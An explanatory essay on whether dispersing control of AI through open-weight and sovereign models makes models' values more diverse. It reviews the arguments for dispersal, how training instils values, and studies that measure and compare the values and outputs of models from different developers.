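# Does dispersing control of AI produce more diverse values in models?

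## The claim, and the steps it depends on

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them moral and political questions, such as whether a doctor may help a patient die, what grown children owe their parents, or who has the better claim to a disputed province. Each model's answers lean towards some views over others, and everyone who uses that model encounters the same leanings. A few companies in the United States and China make the most capable models, so a few outlooks could come to influence what much of the world reads.

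One popular remedy is to disperse control of AI, so that many independent parties train, change and run models. A developer can publish a model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run or alter this "open-weight" model. Governments and local companies can also build national or regional models, often called sovereign AI. Supporters expect several benefits, including value diversity, meaning models that differ in what they treat as right, important or permissible on questions where people disagree.

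That expectation is an empirical claim, and it could turn out false in a way that is easy to miss. Dispersal might only produce models that differ in language, tone or the topics they refuse but still reach the same judgments. For example, if a woman asks whether to leave her job to nurse her father, an assistant with perfect Thai manners may give her the same advice as a Californian one.

### The case for dispersal

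Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that nobody can build an unbiased assistant, because people disagree about what counts as bias, and a correction that satisfies one group offends another. Democracies addressed the same problem in newspapers with a free and diverse press, and LeCun argued that assistants need the same treatment because they will soon stand between people and nearly all the information they receive. Only a few companies can afford to train a capable model from scratch, but if some of them release their models, any group of citizens, charity or government can adapt them on its own data. In his view, this will produce systems that differ in "language, culture, value systems, political opinions".

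LeCun's examples are less clear-cut than the principle. A founder of Infosys was paying to adapt Llama 2, which Meta had released, to India's 22 official languages. A former colleague wanted models in the languages of Senegal so that people there could get medical information, since the country has few doctors. Both projects concern language and access, and both could succeed even if the adapted model made the same judgments as the original. LeCun comes closer to values when he reports that the French government would not accept three West Coast companies controlling its citizens' "digital diet".

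In June 2026 LeCun, who had by then left Meta, repeated the press comparison in a keynote at the United Nations and proposed that countries train one global model together. Each country would digitise its own cultural material, keep it at home, and share only the parameters computed from that material. It could then adapt the global model to its own population. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, has launched this plan as Project Tapestry, with LeCun as chief science adviser. Any differences between the finished models would have to come from how each country adapts the shared one.

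Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, asks for more than adaptation. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he urged every country to build its own large language model from the language and data of its culture. "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history," he said, according to Nvidia's account, which reports that he also called the job neither very costly nor very hard. He warned, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people" (Taipei Times, 2024). He was still making the case at Davos two years later, calling language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource", as Markovitz and Akram (2026) report in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great infrastructure build*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in such projects because it dominates the market for the chips they buy. That doesn't make Huang wrong, but "codifies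 your culture" is a strong claim about what training on national text does to a model, and he offered no test of it.

Lu and Van Kleek (2024) make the most ambitious version of the claim in *Model Plurality*, a position paper. They worry that a homogeneous set of models will favour some values over others and also narrow the categories people think with. Mushkani (2026) raises a similar worry in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, that AI systems fix what counts as an entity, a harm, a benefit or valid evidence. For example, two models might rank liberty and safety differently while both assume that only individual people can be harmed, and not a lineage or a river. Lu and Van Kleek therefore want multiplicity at every level (data, architecture, fine-tuning and the surrounding economy of developers), and they hope that new values will emerge from it. Project Tapestry would fall short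 of that standard because its members would share a base.

The strongest version of the claim is as follows. No model is neutral. Human conceptions of the good life are too varied for one universal model, as Gardels argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*. Communities know their own values better than a distant company does, and open models let them act on that knowledge without paying for the most expensive part of the work. Dispersing control should therefore produce models with more diverse values.

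### Other reasons to want many owners

Much of the support for dispersal has nothing to do with values. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, defends open-weight models by citing cost, competition, customers' control over their own data, and security. It also warns against single points of failure, but it does not give cultural or moral diversity as a reason. Governments may likewise support dispersal simply because they fear losing access to AI. Maddyness reports that LeCun defended national sovereignty in AI at a Paris technology fair in 2026, after foreign users had lost access to certain Anthropic tools. A government with that fear needs a model nobody can switch off, even if its values are the same as those of the model it lost.

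If twenty owners each held an identical copy of one model, they could compete on price, none could cut off the others' customers, and no single party could retune every copy at once, which is a real protection. But their models would all have the same values. An argument for dispersal can therefore succeed on these grounds without showing that dispersal makes models' values more diverse.

### How a model comes to have values

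Developers train a model in stages, and values can enter at each one. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The model starts with random parameters and predicts each fragment of a vast body of text from the fragments before it. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment more probable. It does this by reducing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment xₜ that came next.

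A model's values come from the text, not the formula, because a model that predicts well how people write about divorce must reflect how those writers judge it. Zuckerman (2025) points out in *Gramsci's Nightmare* that the writers are disproportionately Wikipedians, bloggers and other contributors to the open internet of the early 2000s. English makes up roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the training data of GPT-3 and Llama 3, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. Developers also filter the text they collect, and every filter reflects somebody's decision about what is worth learning from.

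Pretraining produces a base model, which does little but continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. The values it learns at this stage come from the writers and their employer's guidelines. For example, the model may learn to list considerations on both sides of abortion or to take a particular side, depending on what the sample answer does.

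Next comes preference optimization, in which raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers usually use these marks to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) objects that such methods aim at an "average" human preference and treat disagreement between people as noise.

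Training can turn a moderate majority among raters into near unanimity in the model. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A about assisted dying and 40 prefer B. Under the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score, so the fitted scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Developers then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. If it was equally likely to give either answer before this training, it ends up favouring A at odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, those odds are about 58 to 1, so it picks A over B about 98% of the time.

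Raters in another country who split 40–60 would push their model just as hard towards B, so this effect could turn a modest difference between two populations into a large one between two models. But if every developer hires similar raters, or copies the answers of the same existing model, the same effect makes the models more alike.

All these stages together produce the model's default, which is how it answers when nobody has told it whose view to take. A user who doesn't think to ask for another view gets the default.

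### How much a newcomer can change

The easiest way to control a model is to give it a written instruction, which requires no training or access to the parameters. A user, or a business that rents the model, can tell it to answer as a Catholic bioethicist or according to the customs of rural Punjab. The instruction doesn't change the developer's defaults, and the model returns to them when the instruction is removed.

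Fine-tuning costs more and lasts longer. The newcomer gathers examples or preference judgments and repeats some post-training on an existing model. How freely the newcomer can change the model depends largely on whose machines run the training. Lawfare contrasts OpenAI with Meta on this point. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune ChatGPT through an interface, on OpenAI's servers and under its rules about the data, while Meta's open Llama weights leave customers freer to make the changes they like. Even with open weights, the newcomer starts from a model that somebody else pretrained.

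With more money and a large body of local text, a newcomer can continue pretraining an existing model, training it to predict text from, say, Thai newspapers and books before any post-training. In practice, this is not always clearly distinct from fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues count Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model as sovereign models, although both are versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on curated data in the local languages.

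Training from scratch is the most expensive option and the only one that lets the newcomer choose the pretraining text. The Korean company Naver, for example, trained HyperCLOVA X primarily on Korean text. LeCun and Huang flatly disagree about the price, and old figures in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* (Slater and Masiello, 2023) suggest why both can sound right. More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM, which writes in 46 languages, with a computing grant worth about €3 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train. A country can have its own model for a modest sum, but its citizens might not choose it over the market leader. In 2026, LeCun called the national models built so far good, "not great".

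### What the sceptics say

Slater and Masiello argue that while a programmer can rewrite any line of open-source code, a developer who takes an open model is locked into the decisions that went into its pretraining, so everyone who built on Meta's LLaMA worked within Meta's choices. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that by the time a company releases a model, it has already settled much of what matters for safety. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that "value-encoding power", the capacity to build particular ethical frameworks into a model, stays concentrated among the creators and contributors even when the model is open. The AI Alliance, which strongly supports openness, concedes that the originators of open-weight models typically keep control of the core decisions about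 data and objectives.

Complete independence from the large companies may not make much difference either. Baack observes in *What should open source AI aspire to be?* that open and proprietary systems remain remarkably similar in design and in how their makers select data. Open projects began by recreating OpenAI's work (the Pile, a public dataset, replicated GPT-3's training data), and they still rely on tools the big companies control.

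*LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) separates pluralism in the process of developing models from pluralism in the values that models express. The sceptics' evidence is almost all about the process, and specifically about who makes the decisions. It shows that Meta chose Llama's pretraining data, but only experiments on the models can settle whether a determined group could change Llama's judgments on assisted dying with a few thousand examples.

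### Five steps

For dispersed control to produce value diversity that reaches people, five things have to happen:

1. Many independent parties gain control over models.
2. They want their models to hold different values.
3. They have the means to instil those values.
4. The resulting models really do judge contested questions differently.
5. People use the different models.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Control can be less dispersed than it looks, since a company that releases weights today may attach stricter terms to the next version or stop releasing them, as Tan and colleagues warn.

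People who adapt a model often don't want to change its values. LeCun's own list of adapters includes a publisher that wants a model to answer questions about its books and companies that want one to look after their customers. They want the model to be accurate about their own material. LeCun also attributes the slant of big companies' models more to their audience than to their engineers' politics, because a large company can't risk offending too many people. A newcomer seeking the same audience would face the same pressure. But values can also change without anyone intending it. A developer who adds Korean text to make a model fluent in Korean may also introduce Korean attitudes.

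A licence may permit changes that its holder lacks the means to make. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a model that anyone may legally modify, but whose fine-tuning takes more computing power than most people can get, for reasons the developer cannot control, such as chip prices or export restrictions. Dispersal can make this problem worse. Tan and colleagues describe how European projects for single languages divided the available public computing power so finely that none had enough to build a frontier model.

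It is hardest to see from outside whether the models then differ in judgment, because a change of values isn't obvious in the way a change of language is. Where a model was built is poor evidence even of how well it knows that country. Chae and colleagues gave ten models exam-style questions about six countries, each set in the country's own language. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B led on the Chinese questions, with 85 per cent correct against 82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but on the Korean ones GPT-4o scored 88 per cent and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X scored 72. These tests measure knowledge of a country's holidays, history and institutions, so a model's score doesn't show whether it shares the country's moral views.

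LeCun told the United Nations audience that "people will just use the best system". Slater and Masiello cite two precedents from other software. Firefox gave people an open alternative, but most stayed with a few dominant browsers. Android is open source, yet Google keeps significant control over its development, and the mobile market remains concentrated.

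## How to tell whether two models hold different values

Researchers usually infer a model's values by asking it questions, turning its answers into numbers, and comparing those numbers with another model's or a human population's. Most of the questions come from surveys that social scientists wrote for people, and language models answer them in unusual ways.

### Surveys written for people

The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has tracked attitudes to religion, family, politics and morality since the early 1980s. Its seventh wave gathered answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). An eighth wave began in January 2024. One block of 19 questions asks people to rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

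The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten questions from the World Values Survey to a map with two axes. The questions cover topics such as trust in strangers, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality and abortion. Principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of answers that best separate the countries, and these become the coordinates. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

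A model that answers the same ten questions can be placed on the same map. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told five OpenAI models to answer as "an average human being", averaged the results over ten variants of that phrase (one model got a single variant), and measured each model's straight-line distance from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt described someone born and living in Jordan, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but the equivalent prompt for Finland increased the distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. The map is easy to read, but two models can share a spot on it and still disagree about abortion, because it reduces ten answers to two coordinates.

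The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) covers what people treat as a moral matter. Its 36 statements concern care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. One reads, "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." Psychologists introduced this version in 2023. The original worked well in Western samples, but a study of 27 countries did not support its five-part structure, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*.

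Even the new version's results need to be compared with human answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Part of a model's apparent similarity to Americans may therefore come from the questionnaire itself, so the study compared the models' lean toward American answers with the lean in the human data.

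GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset drawn from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls, records what share of each country's respondents chose each option. An average would hide this, because a country split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" has the same average as a more polarized one split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) kept only the 94 questions on which Indian and American opinion diverge, so the comparison focuses on questions where it matters whose view a model takes.

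### Forced choices and free answers

Researchers can also give a model dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as whether to lie to save a sick child, and record which value each choice favours. They then rank the values by the share of contests each one wins or by Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The related Bradley–Terry model assigns each value a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to calculate the chance that one value will be chosen over the other. Developers use the same formula to fit reward models.

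In stance classification, the model answers freely, and a person or a second model then labels which position or value the answer supports. Surveys and forced choices instead fix the possible answers in advance, which ordinary users don't do. A researcher posting as Tim on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, used a dataset of free answers scored in this way. It contains several models' answers to 43,960 questions in which two values conflict, along with an automated grader's scores for how strongly each answer expresses each value.

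Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each model. In Grok-4's ranking, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" has −3.41, which implies that Grok-4 would choose drama in more than 99.9 per cent of evenly phrased contests. For GPT-4.1-mini, with strengths of 1.71 and −0.02, the figure is about 85 per cent. In a separate check, rankings fitted to nine-tenths of the questions predicted the answers to the rest with 88.1 per cent accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So some models have much firmer rankings than others, though a firm ranking can still be about prose style, as it is here.

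### Comparing two sets of answers

Once two respondents have answered the same items, a common way to compare them is cosine similarity on mean-centred answers. Subtract each respondent's own average from each of their answers, then compute

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where a and b are the two lists of centred answers. The result runs from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (opposite patterns), and it equals the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists. Suppose two human groups and two models rate four items from 1 to 5.

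| Respondent | Answers | Minus the average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Group P | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| Group Q | 1, 2, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 1, 2 |
| Model A | 4, 5, 1, 2 | 1, 2, −2, −1 |
| Model B | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 2, 1, −2, −1 |

The squares in each centred row add up to 10, so the similarity between two rows is the sum of their products divided by 10. For A and P that sum is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, which gives 0.8. A scores −0.8 with Q, B scores 0.9 with P, and A and B score 0.9 with each other. The two models disagree about which of the first two items matters most, but both are close to P, and anyone from group Q would find them about equally foreign.

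Centring corrects for respondents who give high marks to everything. Without it, P and Q would score 0.57 with each other although their answers are exactly opposed. But centring also hides differences in overall level. If one model rates divorce, abortion and euthanasia 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 for justifiability and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, their similarity is a perfect 1, although only the first rates them as justifiable. A model that answers 3.2, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.8 to the four items above also scores 1 with P, although its answers show hardly any view. Similarity scores therefore need to be reported with the raw answers. The same formula can compare whole texts through their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), but the score then reflects topic and style as well as judgment.

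### When the format moves the answer

Comparing models by their survey answers assumes that a model gives roughly the same answer however the question is put. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. They changed only the presentation of 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either the option's number or its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of different countries' average answers.

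Indirect questions did no better. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to rate the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. Some of these changes may be meaningful. A person who has to give reasons may also decide differently, and the reasoned answer might be the better guide to what that person values.

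Two further assumptions failed. The first was that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on the rest. When Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched the full six-dimension grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result counts against short questionnaires in general. The second assumption was that a prompt can make a model answer like the people of a given country. Across 15 countries, the prompted models' answers lay 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers lay from one another. Automatically optimised prompts reduced this to 1.94 times. Tao and colleagues, however, had found that such prompts helped for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. Part of the conflict may come from Tao and colleagues' measure, which reduces ten answers to two coordinates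 and so leaves fewer ways to differ from human answers than 180 separate answers do.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined the well-known result that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment had forced the model to choose whose lives to save. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries.

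These results do not make surveys of models worthless, and Khan and colleagues say as much. They also leave a gap. If reversing the options pushes every model the same way, a comparison between two models that saw the same format could survive intact. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, address this by comparing a model's instability with the differences between models. They put the ten map questions to twelve models in English, repeating one wording ten times and then trying 30 wordings that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. For each model m and question q they computed

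NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation across the repeats, σ_prompt the standard deviation across the wordings, and σ_culture the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answer exceeds the typical spread between models.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent. Abortion was the least reliable question. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the reference wording. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. The broad finding still held, because every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. It is therefore much safer to claim that models in general lean towards self-expression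 than to claim that one model's values match those of a particular country, such as Finland.

A careful study can probably do better than the 42 per cent figure suggests. Nine of the twelve models were small open-weight models, with a median ratio of 1.05. The median for the three commercial models was 0.46, though this understates their noise because the researchers couldn't fully vary the random seed. The ratio is also for a question asked only once. If the errors from different wordings are independent, averaging over 30 wordings cuts the noise by a factor of about 5.

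Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, altered factual and value questions in seven ways for four families of models. They measured consistency as the share of variants on which a model gave its most common answer. Consistency was somewhat lower on value questions (0.787) than on factual ones (0.849). On value questions, it was 0.328 when the options were shuffled, 0.888 when the question was paraphrased and 0.933 when words were replaced with near-synonyms. Much of the instability therefore comes from the order of the options, so researchers should concentrate on varying that order and averaging the results. Kamal and colleagues conclude that surveys remain usable if researchers check and report their robustness.

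Averaging a model's answers over many wordings of a question doesn't help if the model refuses every one. Llama 3.1-8B declined the abortion and homosexuality questions in all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. Models tend to refuse the questions that best separate human cultures, so researchers who want complete data have a reason to avoid those questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* lists the risk of refusals as a drawback of both the abortion and homosexuality items. A study can therefore report that models agree after leaving out the topics on which they might disagree.

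### Whether stated values predict decisions

People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with their behavior. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a model, and several papers from 2026 support their warning.

For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, two language models wrote possible actions that expressed psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Five American and five Chinese models then chose among four actions at a time and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. The correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and the profile of its choices was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks, so the gap isn't unique to models. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues,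 2026) likewise found that people's questionnaire answers barely predict their priorities in concrete situations.

Across rewordings, the choices varied by 2.5 per cent of their average, compared with 9.3 per cent for the questionnaire scores. One difference between models appeared only on the questionnaire, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other nine models, while every other pair exceeded 0.85. In the scenarios, every pair of models reached at least 0.99.

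Some of that near-unanimity may come from the test itself. The average American participant also matched the models at 0.99, which suggests that certain kinds of action suit the typical Reddit dilemma, whoever is choosing. Totals over thousands of dilemmas can also hide disagreement about particular ones. But the Gemini result is still a reason to be wary of claiming a difference in values based on a questionnaire.

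How closely a model's stated values match its choices in dilemmas depends on whether it may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values for 24 models, once from abstract comparisons between values and once from 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences remained. When models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they abstained so often that few choices were left from which to rank their values. Perhaps such models judge case by case and have no general ranking of values.

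Those judgments can be quite predictable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each with four graded attributes such as safety and effectiveness. They estimated from past choices how much weight a model gave each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. The attribute a model named as most important was the one with the largest estimated weight only about 61 per cent of the time. Watching what a model chooses is therefore a better way to learn its priorities than asking the model about them.

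### Four tests of a real difference

This evidence suggests four tests for any report that two models hold different values:

1. The difference is larger than each model's own variation under rewording, including changes to the order of the options.
2. It concerns contested judgments, meaning questions on which human groups actually divide.
3. It holds in concrete decisions as well as in questionnaire answers.
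4. It is sizeable beside the differences between human groups on the same questions.

The second test rules out exam-style questions about a country's holidays and institutions, stylistic traits such as Grok-4's tendency toward drama, and refusals. If one model discusses abortion and another declines, users will notice, but the refusal gives no evidence of how the second model would judge the issue.

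*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) offers a practical way to run the third test. A model first marks each of Schwartz's ten values as one to encourage, discourage or leave alone when advising a particular user. It then writes the advice, with and without reasoning first, and researchers check whether the same values appear in it. A difference between models that nobody has checked in this way may be real, but it has been shown only in their stated values.

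Models A and B show why the fourth test matters. Their disagreement might persist however the questions are worded, concern assisted dying, and carry over into the advice they give, but they would still score 0.9 with each other, while groups P and Q score −1. The result also depends on which human groups are chosen, because a gap that looks large compared with the difference between Norway and Sweden may look trivial compared with the one between Norway and Jordan.

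## How alike models from different developers are

Most research on this question compares what models write, because text is easy to collect and score by computer. But these scores reflect topic and style as well as judgment. If two assistants discussed the same considerations about assisted dying in almost the same words but gave opposite advice, a program that compares whole texts would rate their replies as nearly identical. Comparing texts shows how much variety people encounter when they switch models, but researchers need to compare judgments to learn whether the models' values differ.

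### Similar text

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for the claim that models from different developers write alike. The researchers collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many good answers, such as requests for a story or a slogan. They had each model answer 100 of these 50 times each, then computed the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers. Across the 25 models in the main comparison, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was almost as similar to GPT-4o, from the American developer OpenAI (0.81), as to Qwen-Max, from the Chinese developer Alibaba (0.82).

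Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe slim phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues also reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores lacked a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request will score far higher than that whatever they say, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request.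 They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original paper's threshold for convergence.

An average similarity of 0.71 between two developers' models is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score, while 0.82 is clearly higher. Some convergence remains after the correction, because pairs of answers in the original data score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

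The metaphors are better evidence than the embeddings, because one can count what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, and in 90.2 per cent of a set of answers from 43 of the original study's models. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the answers from the original models. So the original paper was wrong about the second cluster but right that one metaphor dominated. Time was also a convenient example, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

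Neither team collected human answers, so neither could say whether people's answers would have been more varied. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, using a public collection of requests that volunteers had answered. They took 390 requests in 13 languages, with about three human answers each, and gave each request 50 times to each of 23 open-weight models from five families.

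| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Switching models adds variety, closing slightly more than half the gap between asking one model twice and asking two people. That is a reason to have many models, at least for someone who wants story ideas. But two models were still more alike than two people in 245 of 253 pairings, and the other eight all involved very small models whose writing breaks down outside English. Even the two least similar model families had an average similarity of 0.717.

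The comparison with people is imperfect because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and longer texts may resemble each other for that reason alone. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed, but they did not repeat the check for pairs of different models. They tested no proprietary models, so the figures leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

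The pattern held in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Basque is also one of the languages the models handle worst. Across the study, the better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language were compared with people's. Davey and colleagues don't claim that competence causes uniformity, but if it does, making models fluent in a neglected language could also make their answers in it more alike.

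### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared models by counting exact matches between one-word answers, without using embeddings. He gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", repeating each prompt eight times in fresh conversations. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

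To compare models, Parikh gave each answer a surprisal score, which measures how unexpected it is given what all the other models said:

s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of distinct answers. Because 1 is added to the count, an answer that no other model gave gets a high score instead of an infinite one. A model's overall score is the average across all its answers. Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the other models are half as likely to give that answer.

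Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers to the tree question, 790 of them "oak", and there are ten distinct answers in all. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. A tree the other models named only twice scores 8.1 bits, and one they never named scores 9.7.

Grouped by the kind of developer, the averages were as follows.

| Group | Models | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers | 53 | 1.54 |
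| Enterprise models | 7 | 1.56 |
| Chinese developers | 27 | 1.59 |
| Search-based model | 1 | 2.03 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Persona- and community-tuned models | 6 | 2.50 |

The gap of 0.05 bits between the American and Chinese groups means the Chinese models' answers were only about 3 per cent less likely than the American models' answers to come from the other models. That is strong evidence against a general split between the two countries' models. If all 27 Chinese models had named one tree and all the other models another, only a quarter of the other models would have shared each Chinese model's answer. The Chinese models would then have scored about 2 bits and the rest about 0.4.

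The six persona- and community-tuned models, which include Hermes 4 70B and MythoMax, look more promising for supporters of dispersal. They come closest in the census to what LeCun hopes for, with outsiders taking a model and giving it a character of their own. Their average is nearly one bit above that of the leading US developers, so their answers were about half as likely to come from the other models.

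Most of that extra divergence comes from how widely these models sample. The program running a model usually picks each fragment of text at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this favours the most likely fragment. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely one.

With the numbers above, a model that answers "oak" half the time and otherwise names trees that hardly any other model mentions would average about 4 bits in normal use and 0.09 at temperature 0. Its most common answer is the same as the other models', but it gives different answers more often than they do.

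When Parikh repeated the whole census at temperature 0, several of the most unusual models became more conventional. The unusualness score of WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, making it the most conventional of the 105 models. Hermes 4 70B, which had scored 3.68 bits, fell by 1.85. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open model, fell from 5.30 bits to 3.32 but remained the most unusual.

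The repeat was inconclusive for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, because they were served in a way that ignored the temperature setting. Parikh therefore also scored each model on its most common answer in the ordinary census. On this measure, WizardLM-2 fell to 1.95 bits, a smaller drop than at temperature 0, and Phi-4 and Hermes 4 70B stayed first and second. So the models' preferred answers also account for some of the difference.

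Wide sampling matters to users because the randomly drawn answers they receive will be more varied, but it is a poor substitute for a different outlook. A model that supports assisted dying in six conversations out of ten and opposes it in four is less predictable than one that supports it every time, yet both support it by default.

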